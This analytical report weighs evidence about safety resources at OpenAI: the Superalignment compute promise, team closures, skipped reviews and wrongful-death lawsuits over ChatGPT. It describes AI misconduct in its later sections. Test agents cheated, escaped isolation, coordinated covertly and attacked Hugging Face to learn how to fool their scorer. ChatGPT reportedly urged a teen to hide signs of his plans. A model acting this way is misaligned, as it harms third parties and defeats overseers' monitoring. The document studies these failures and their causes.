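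The New Mexico ruling's findings on reports of child sexual abuse are the closest it comes to a staffing problem. American companies send these reports to a national clearing house, which passes them on to the police. Meta was sending many without a person reviewing them first. A police commander testified that his unit therefore needed a warrant to open about 75 per cent of Meta's reports for New Mexico, a higher rate than for any other platform, and that most of them were "junk tips".

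This is a good example of how missing staff can cause harm, because each step is visible. Nobody at Meta checked the report, so the police had to get a warrant, which took time from other cases. But the harm the judge described was a burden on the police and the courts. He did not find that Meta's failure to review a report led to the abuse of a particular child, or that Meta lacked the staff to review reports. The company may have preferred to automate the work.

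According to Judge Biedscheid's summary, Meta argued that New Mexico's shortage of police was an independent cause of the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. Biedscheid agreed that the police were short of resources, but he rejected Meta's conclusion because a company "cannot outsource the consequences of problems" that its own platforms create. The case file contains many other references to shortages, of psychiatrists, school counsellors and hospital beds, but these also concern New Mexico rather than Meta's own staffing.

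His order could eventually provide some evidence about staffing. Meta must have a person review every report of new abuse images involving New Mexico users before it goes to the clearing house, and must have a person review users' reports of child exploitation within 48 hours. If fewer reports were useless and the police solved more cases than before, that would suggest that the human reviewers had helped. The order lasts five years, not counting the time taken by any appeal if Meta posts a bond.

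## Claims about safety resources at AI companies

Since 2023, people who worked on safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, have made accusations similar to those of the insiders at NASA, Boeing and Facebook. Some of the most important are about compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models. A research team with plenty of staff can still achieve little if it can't get enough chips for its experiments.

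Outsiders have much less information about AI companies than investigators of the shuttle losses had about NASA, whose budgets and staff counts they could read, so the strength of a claim depends heavily on its source. An admission by the company is usually the best evidence, because the company would rather not make it. Documents from the time come next, followed by sworn testimony, which the other side's lawyers can challenge. Several independent sources are weaker than testimony but better than one. This order is only a rule of thumb, because a reporter or lawyer can quote a document selectively, and people who all heard a story from the same colleague count as one source.

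### The promise to the Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment, to be led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to find out how humans could keep control of superintelligence, meaning hypothetical AI systems much smarter than people.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of a promise about compute. Just after introducing the team, OpenAI says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it says it is dedicating the same share "over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and that it expects "many teams to contribute". Leike said at the time that 20 per cent of compute "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating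 ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

He resigned ten months later. In posts quoted by CNN (2024), he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". As co-leader he would have seen this himself, but he gave no figure.

Four days after those posts, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the Superalignment team. They said the team had never received anything close to a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. The sources said that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for more, and that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

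Five of the six said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman returned within days. The sixth said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. This disagreement makes it less likely that they were all repeating one story. If the sixth was right, the shortage began in the summer, so it can't have started as a punishment for Sutskever's vote in the autumn.

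Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the *New Yorker* that it got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute, according to passages from their April 2026 article quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter post. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. If the estimate counts chips, it may therefore overstate the team's share of computing power. For example, if an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, a team with 2 per cent of the chips, all of them old, would have about 0.7 per cent of the computing power. The researchers believed the company was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

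Some people may have spoken to both publications, so there may be fewer than ten separate sources. The team had only about 25 members when OpenAI closed it, and Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Even so, no published account has the team getting close to a fifth, and OpenAI has not offered a different figure for the team.

### What 20 per cent would have meant

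Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the 20 per cent was a share of. If it had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, a fifth of that would be 20 units, or 5 units a year spread evenly over four years. If the company's yearly compute use then grew from 100 units to 300, those 5 units would be only 1.7 per cent of it.

| Reading of the promise | Units for alignment each year | Share when OpenAI uses 100 units a year | Share when it uses 300 |
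|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, however much it grows | 20, rising to 60 | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20% | 6.7% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 amount, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 5% | 1.7% |
| The same total, with 1 unit a year at first and 17 in the fourth year | 1, then 17 | 1% | 0.3%, then 5.7% |

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the figure. The source thought it could have meant 20 per cent a year, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year.

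OpenAI's wording supports reading its promise as a fixed amount of compute. The promise covered a fifth of what the company had "secured to date" in July 2023, although many people took it to mean a fifth of all future compute. "Over the next four years" most naturally means that the compute would be spread evenly over that period, but the company did not promise equal instalments.

On this reading, the leaked figures are less damning than they look. If OpenAI's compute had grown to between 250 and 500 units a year, a team with 1 to 2 per cent of it could have been getting its even share of 5 units. That would have been very fast growth for the ten months that the team existed, though not impossible for an AI company in those years. If compute had hardly grown, the team was getting 1 or 2 units instead of 5. Kahn's sources don't settle the matter either, because an even share for ten months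 would have been only about 4 per cent of the July 2023 amount, far less than 20 per cent.

However, an even spread doesn't explain how OpenAI's executives reportedly behaved. According to the *New Yorker*, Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had been providing 5 units a year as planned, she could have told him the team was on schedule. Her reported answer suggests executives thought they had promised more than they were willing to give. But this is an account of a private conversation, and an e-mail would be better evidence.

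The company also disagreed with its critics about who was supposed to get the compute. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz in the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise, and requested the actual percentage only if the answer was no. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would keep its promise to give 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research "over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), so he did not need to give the actual percentage. Altman posted that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

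The 2023 announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But they were to contribute to aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer. If that existing work also counts, the company could have kept much of its promise without changing anything.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, may have had a sincere reason for preferring the broader version. In their reply to Leike, they emphasised rigorous testing and argued that practical experience would guide later work. Someone who believes this could reasonably move chips from research on future systems to tests of the next model. That belief would justify revising the promise, but it doesn't show that the promise had the broader meaning from the start.

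The evidence is strong that Superalignment got far less than a fifth of OpenAI's compute. The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise as written is weaker, because the four years it promised run until July 2027. The company could in theory still make up the difference, but without the team it had called its main bet.

### Whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied the report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts. Constantin's publication, The Next Web, first repeated the newspaper's report, then admitted a day later that it should have asked OpenAI for comment.

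| | Reports based on the *Financial Times* | OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| The team | Disbanded at the end of July | "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" |
| The staff | Senior people took on the work inside existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job | "Strong research leaders" cover each subject |
| The leader | Dylan Scandinaro stays at OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself | Does not mention him. The research leaders report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety |
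| The work | Continues, divided by subject | Continues under leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement |

The two accounts largely agree about the work, so the dispute is mostly about whether these people still form a team. The argument over Facebook's Civic Integrity team was similar, except that Facebook admitted breaking up the team. The two accounts of OpenAI's team may even agree about Scandinaro. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian article, reports that he came from Anthropic, another AI company, in February and would now focus on self-improving AI. That is one of the three subjects in OpenAI's statement, so he may be one of its research leaders.

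For safety, it matters more whether anyone still considers the results together. Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, because all the research leaders report to her. But a head of safety has other duties, and a dedicated team may notice things that she has no time to look for. Suppose one group finds a model fairly good at breaking into computers, and another finds it fairly good at improving its own code. Neither result might seem alarming alone, so someone has to think about them together. An organisation chart would show who receives both results, but not how much time that person spends on them or whether they can delay a release.

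News outlets in several countries repeated the report that OpenAI had disbanded the team, but they all relied on the *Financial Times* and added no evidence of their own. The reported change came after OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, so it could not have caused that attack.

Some of the people responsible for safety had left. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) names Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, and Chloe Bakalar, the ethics chief, among recent departures. Adnkronos describes Heidecke as the head of safety, a title OpenAI now gives Jain, so the company seems to have filled his post. If so, his departure was not a staffing cut, though the company still lost what he knew about its models.

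### What happened to people from earlier teams

OpenAI had already closed two teams besides Superalignment: AGI Readiness in late 2024 and Mission Alignment in early 2026, according to Adnkronos. AGI Readiness studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person, and how to reduce them.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, described the team's closure to a federal jury in Oakland in May 2026. She was a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found and now competes with through his company xAI. Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Campbell testified that OpenAI gave team members the chance to find other jobs in the company. She saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left.

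As with Facebook's Civic Integrity team, the offer of other jobs doesn't show that the work continued. But Campbell could be certain only about her own choice, and some of her colleagues may have found similar work elsewhere at OpenAI.

According to the same article, OpenAI told Campbell at the end of 2024 that it would also disband Superalignment. Kahn had reported that closure seven months earlier, within days of it happening, so his date is more reliable. Either Campbell or the article's reporter probably conflated the two closures. This error is no reason to doubt her account of her own team.

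*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former AI governance researcher at OpenAI, that nearly half of the staff who had once worked there on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. This is one person's count, and he had left too. It also leaves out people who joined. If 14 out of 30 people leave and 10 join, nearly half have left, but the group is only 13 per cent smaller. The estimate is therefore some evidence that experienced people were unhappy or had better offers, but much weaker evidence about how many people were working on long-term risks by August 2024.

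### Safety reviews and testing time

Campbell also testified that Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors, released a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), a TechCrunch article. She did not think the model presented a huge risk, but she objected to the precedent because she wanted reliable procedures in place before the technology became more powerful.

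Musk's lawyers had called her, and she had earlier joined 11 other former employees in filing a brief in the case, as Fortune (2025) reported. A witness trying to help Musk as much as possible would have been tempted to exaggerate the danger, so she is more believable for having played it down. Another signer, Markov, told Fortune that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won, because he had put much of his savings into OpenAI shares.

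Another former employee supports her account of India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the *New Yorker* that the required review "just was kind of completely ignored", according to thezvi. The magazine also reported that an employee asked a board member, Natasha McCauley, whether she knew about "the breach" in India, which Altman had not mentioned during many hours of briefings. TechCrunch lists the incident among the reasons the board briefly fired Altman in 2023.

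These accounts describe a company skipping a procedure. None of them mentions anyone protesting before the release, so it would be wrong to call this an overruled objection. They also leave unclear how much of the blame belongs to OpenAI, since Microsoft released the model. The dates of the release and the review would confirm the order of events, and messages between the two companies might show whether OpenAI could have stopped the release.

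A different accusation at the trial also concerned a GPT-4 model and the same safety board. In a sworn video deposition, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had decided a new model did not need the board's review. She said this was false, according to AI Directory. Musk's lawyer made a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo. Murati's testimony was about whether Altman misled her over the need for a review, whereas the India dispute was about whether a review came too late. Any written advice from the legal team would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

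The jury also heard from David Schizer, an expert on how nonprofit organisations should be run. He said a board could not accept a release without a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he assumed the facts were as Musk's lawyer described them, so his opinion isn't evidence that the description was accurate. He also estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 from his work on the case.

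Claims that a company rushed its safety tests need a different comparison, between the time allowed and the time the tests need. A week may be enough for a short list of automated tests but far too little for a study of how people misuse a model. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's safety team had sped through its tests of GPT-4o, a new model, to meet a May launch date the company had set itself. An oversight letter reproduced by Longterm Wiki repeats this account. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI therefore conceded that there was time pressure, but not that anyone left out a test.

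The claim became slightly stronger as others repeated it. The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, described staff as claiming that OpenAI had "haphazardly rushed" the tests. A team can hurry through a complete set of tests without being haphazard. To find out which happened, an investigator would need the list of planned tests and the date and result of each one. The investigator would then check whether any result arrived after managers had decided to launch.

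The best-documented objection at OpenAI is more recent. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* article carried by Business Standard, reports that two employees e-mailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face. They said that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

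"Overruled" is more accurate than the headline's "ignored", because the executives replied. The concern reached people who could act, and *New York Times* reporters saw the messages. The executives' reported reason was the schedule. Before Challenger's launch, NASA's managers at least offered technical reasons for doubting the engineers. OpenAI's executives may have had technical reasons too, and the full exchange would show whether they discussed the danger and thought it small.

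When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it said that it had spent weeks on human tests and the equivalent of over 700,000 hours of automated testing on an A100, a type of AI chip. The figure appears in The Tribune's *OpenAI names ex-Uber India head Prabhjeet Singh as India MD*. It equals 1,000 such chips running for 29 days, or 100,000 running for seven hours. Like Facebook's totals, the figure means little without a total to compare it with, such as the compute used to train the model. The testing was also meant to make the model harder to misuse, so the figure doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on the problem that Superalignment had worked on.

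### Other AI companies

OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She had worked on safety at OpenAI and could describe it from experience. Her comparison with xAI is much weaker evidence, as the word "speculative" suggests, and it doesn't show how many safety staff either company had. xAI's safety record became an issue at the trial despite Musk's fight to keep it out, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

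Twitter, another of Musk's companies, dissolved a team that studied the ethics of its algorithms after he bought the company in 2022. Twitter was a different business from xAI, so this can't show how xAI staffs its safety work. But in Hindustan Times' *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*, Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, explained that it was an engineering unit inside the main product organisation. She said that a team in a policy or research department has to wait for an invitation before it can influence a product. Two companies could therefore employ the same number of safety staff and give them very different amounts of power.

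None of this evidence shows whether Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta gives AI safety a larger share of its staff or compute than OpenAI does. The requests that Mark Zuckerberg refused or left unanswered at Meta concerned teenagers on Instagram, not the company's AI models. Any claim about safety staffing at these companies should count as unchecked until someone compares it with a dated staff list or budget.

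The many accusations against OpenAI don't show that it is the worst of these companies. It publicly promised a specific percentage of its computing power to safety work, which critics could check. Musk's lawsuit then brought its former employees and executives into court. A company that made no such promise can't be accused of breaking it, though its safety team may be even shorter of computing power.

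### Records that outsiders cannot see

OpenAI could settle several of these disputes with records it probably has. For example, Kahn describes compute budgets as quarterly, which implies that a few documents cover Superalignment's whole existence.

| Claim | Best evidence so far | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment got 1–2% of OpenAI's compute | Several sources, who may overlap | Compute budgets from July 2023 to May 2024 |
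| OpenAI broke its 20% promise | A document containing the promise, but no agreed schedule | A list of the projects that OpenAI counts, with their compute, up to July 2027 |
| Nearly half of the long-term safety staff left | One source | Staff lists from early 2024 and that August |
| OpenAI divided the Preparedness work by subject | Company admission | None needed |
| OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team | One newspaper's report, which OpenAI denies | Organisation charts from June and August 2026 |
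| GPT-4 reached users in India before its safety review | Sworn testimony, supported by another former employee | The dates of the release and the review |
| Altman misled Murati about the need for a review | Sworn testimony | The legal team's advice |
| OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests | One newspaper's report, and an admission that the launch was stressful | The test plan and dated results |
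| Executives put the schedule ahead of a warning about monitoring | Documents seen by the *New York Times* | The complete e-mails |

Outsiders also can't tell how many employees had similar complaints and kept quiet. Until 2024, an employee's silence was poor evidence of satisfaction, because people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused or broke the agreement risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about the threat to their shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Kwon later told the senators that the company would not enforce such agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

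Even with complete budgets, people would disagree about what counts as safety. In 2023 OpenAI's main method of controlling its models was to train them on people's ratings of their answers. This training makes a model less likely to give dangerous advice, but also more pleasant to use and easier to sell. For the same work, a company could report spending a very high percentage of its budget on safety if it counted all such training, or perhaps 1 per cent if it counted only research on future systems.

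## Claims that weak safety work at AI companies caused harm

Critics have blamed weak safety work at AI companies for three harms. Some people killed themselves or developed delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. People used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of others without their consent. To make their case, the critics have to show both that the safety work was weak and that better work would have prevented the harm.

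### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began telling it about suicidal thoughts. He killed himself on 11 April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over GPT-4o, the model he had been talking to, in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

The Raines argue that their son Adam's conversations with ChatGPT contributed to his death, and that OpenAI's haste made those conversations dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that Altman moved up the launch to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". A jury could blame the conversations for Adam's death without accepting that more testing would have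 changed them.

ChatGPT kept a record of the conversations, so the evidence about them is unusually detailed. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter article by Orlins that is very critical of OpenAI, summarises the family's figures. According to these, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. Between January and April, his chats rose from a few dozen a day to a few hundred, and the share about self-harm rose tenfold.

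This pattern could mean that ChatGPT was making him worse, or that he was getting worse for other reasons and turned to it more often. ChatGPT's replies are better evidence than the totals. In late March, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, he wrote that he wanted someone at home to find a sign of his plans and stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to leave it where his family could see it. If he followed that advice, they lost a chance to intervene.

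Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blames his "misuse" of it. OpenAI's terms of service prohibited asking for advice about suicide. The company also told the court that Adam had written about having suicidal thoughts since he was 11, asking people for help and being ignored, and taking more of a medicine that he said made his depression worse. It added that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services over 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards by claiming to be inventing a character for a story.

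Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a serious alternative explanation for his death, which makes it harder to say that he would have lived without ChatGPT. But someone already at risk may also be more easily harmed by a bad reply, and the substantial-factor test allows for more than one cause.

The crisis referrals support both sides, because they show that some safeguards worked but also that ChatGPT was responding to signs of danger while the conversations continued. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, or roughly a dozen times for each referral, though one reply may contain several mentions. The terms of service are relevant to who was responsible, but not to how the replies affected him.

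### Whether longer testing would have found the danger

Other families have made stronger accusations about the testing. Fortune (2025) reported that the parents of Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, called his death the foreseeable result of an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of tests into a week. OpenAI has admitted only that the launch was stressful.

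Even if the families are right about the week, they still need to show that a longer schedule would have included the right test. According to Tech Policy Press, the Raines argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o for long conversations but checked its safety almost entirely with single, unconnected prompts. They infer this from a document that OpenAI published with a later model, GPT-5, so the original test plan for GPT-4o would be better evidence.

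More time might not have helped if the tests covered only opening messages. A model might respond safely to 99.9 per cent of opening messages about suicide but to only 95 per cent of those that come after 100 earlier messages. Testing opening messages for a month would give a more precise estimate of the first rate without measuring the second. OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The families' best argument is therefore that a team with more time or authority would have designed different tests. That is plausible, but it adds another uncertain step to the claim.

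Several families also blame GPT-4o's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI admitted this fault in one version, which it released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew within days for that reason. In May the company said it had not been testing specifically for sycophancy before releases. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because it did well in trials with users, a decision it later called wrong.

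Adam Raine died two weeks before that update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. The episode is still useful evidence of how OpenAI made decisions about GPT-4o. OpenAI had no test for the problem, and when people noticed it anyway, the company gave more weight to favourable figures than to their doubts, a difficulty that more testers would also have faced.

The time between the launch and the death also weakens the argument about the rushed week. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, eleven months before Adam died, and could have used those months to run any test it had skipped. But this strengthens a different accusation, that OpenAI neglected the danger after the launch.

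Some of the behaviour was also deliberate. According to eWeek, a member of OpenAI's safety team told the *New York Times* that the company had trained ChatGPT not to end a conversation when a user brought up suicide. There is a reasonable case for this, since a person in distress may feel worse if the chatbot stops answering. Orlins adds that in February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of subjects ChatGPT must not discuss. Longer testing might only have confirmed that the model was behaving as the company intended. If these choices contributed to Adam's death, the remedy was to choose different behaviour for ChatGPT.

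The families have considerable evidence from the logs that GPT-4o's replies were dangerous and may have contributed to some deaths. The evidence that a short testing period caused those deaths is much weaker.

### Where the cases stand

At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the California state lawsuits to be coordinated, so one court handles them together. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases and reports that the judge paused them until a trial judge took over. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. In the order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Murphy declined to include one case for now, which may explain the difference.

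National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes claims in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to hurt themselves. Coordination lets the families share the evidence they obtain from OpenAI, which could include the test plan for GPT-4o.

In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, is suing OpenAI. Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate claims that this "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with ChatGPT, which allegedly told him that his mother was trying to kill him. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit because his mother's estate was already suing in state court, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t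 pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that encouraging a man to harm himself and encouraging him to harm someone else raise different questions of causation, but he did not decide either question. The estate's claim is about ChatGPT as a whole, so proving it would not show that hurried testing caused the deaths.

Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October. One is by the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. They say he had no history of mental illness, so OpenAI may not be able to point to such a history as it does in Raine's case. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that his parents blame OpenAI for not alerting them. The worrying conversations began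 in January 2026, some 20 months after GPT-4o's launch, and LBCI does not name the model. A rushed week of tests in 2024 would therefore be a poor explanation for this death, whatever ChatGPT's role in it.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could break into software. The models worked as agents, carrying out many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had meant each agent to work in isolation, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data.

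OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several causes of the incident. Training had rewarded one of the main models for complex cheating, which it resorted to increasingly often as training went on. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that might have had no solution. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Some agents also adopted goals from other agents' messages.

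The other causes had more to do with OpenAI's staff and procedures. The company had not applied the safeguards in its public products to these tests. In late May, one of its teams had noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board, but the people who dealt with the resulting trouble in July did not know how significant these findings were.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 joined the attack. They had already found a way to cheat on the test, but they wrongly feared that its automatic scorer would detect the cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool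 it.

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they agreed to study only the agents' behaviour during one week. Their agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its investigation. Their evidence about the agents' motives is therefore independent, but the evidence about monitoring and management comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI did not list a shortage of safety staff among the causes. A company facing investigations would have little reason to mention a shortage, so its omission is only weak evidence against one. After the attack, OpenAI moved staff to security and safety work and said it would use significantly more compute for monitoring. This suggests it now thinks these areas had too few resources. American courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of negligence, partly because companies might then avoid making them.

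### How much better monitoring would have helped

Investigators can repeat the events behind this harm with and without a safeguard, which they could not do for the loss of a shuttle. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise computer systems during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT. This is far better evidence of what a safeguard would have changed than an engineer's opinion, although OpenAI ran the experiment itself and METR and Redwood did not check it.

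OpenAI removed some of these safeguards to find out what its models could do without them. That reason applies less well to monitoring, since a company can watch a model without restricting it. OpenAI was already using monitors on many other projects to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

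That estimate may be too favourable. OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, using what it had learned about this attack, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and no one stopped the tests in response to the warning signs in May. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

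OpenAI's two accounts of the early warning signs differ slightly. In its technical report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company wrote that some signs "could have triggered an earlier response". In its public summary, it wrote "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault.

The evidence that an objection was overruled is stronger here than the evidence that there were too few safety staff, because the two employees who e-mailed executives about poor monitoring months before the attack described the same weakness that OpenAI later identified. It is still unclear whether the changes they wanted would have covered these particular tests.

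According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents in the following weeks, in which their models had hacked real systems during testing. This makes it less likely that conditions specific to OpenAI, such as the closure of one of its teams, were the whole cause of its incident. But if all three companies monitored their tests poorly, that could still have been a cause at each.

### Which team closures came early enough

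OpenAI reportedly closed its Preparedness team at the end of July, though the company denies this. The reported closure came more than two weeks after the attack ended, so it cannot have caused the attack. The attack might have influenced the reorganisation, but the order of events does not prove that it did. The closure could make future harm more likely, although TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives a case for dividing up the work, because people may assess a risk better when they sit beside the engineers building the model.

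The closures of Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment came early enough to have contributed to the harm, as did the 2024 departure of Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, according to Gizmodo. Someone who blames these changes has to explain what the missing people would have done about the July tests. Superalignment's research might have led to better-behaved agents or better monitors, but nobody has shown that any of these teams would have supervised the tests. TNW dates Johannes Heidecke's departure as head of safety only to July, and whether it could have contributed depends on whether he left before or after the 11th.

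### David Robinson's argument about culture

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches, and published an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argued that the problem went deeper than any rule or team. *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*, a Romanian article from CursDeGuvernare, traces his concern to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then improving its safeguards. Robinson believes this method makes periodic failures certain, and that they will become larger as the systems become more capable.

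He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had not met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. OpenAI could check this resource claim about expertise against its staff's CVs, as it may have employed people with that experience whom he had not met.

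Robinson's claim that failures are certain is true of almost any activity that continues long enough. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. If each launch had a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be 46 per cent over 12 launches and 92 per cent over 50. If better practices cut the risk to 0.5 per cent per launch, the chance over 50 launches would fall to 22 per cent. Even aviation, one of his models for safety practice, had the 737 MAX crashes. He therefore needs evidence that OpenAI's methods make failures more frequent or more serious than another approach would.

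In the days before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI fixed the fault it could see and carried on before it understood the wider problem, which is the habit that Robinson criticises. On 4 July the agents' activity caused part of OpenAI's internal system to fail. Staff opened a security investigation, blocked one route that the agents had used, rebuilt the system and resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. The example does not fit perfectly, because the main model was for internal use, not public deployment.

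According to Financial Express, OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It did pause some training after the attack, which shows that it can stop, but Robinson complains that it waits for something to go wrong first. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that OpenAI also promised more work with outside evaluators and faster detection of bad behaviour during training.

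OpenAI had defended its method more fully in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that earlier tests had not revealed. They suspended access, designed new tests and protections, and allowed limited use again. OpenAI concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment. It published this account on 20 July, the day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

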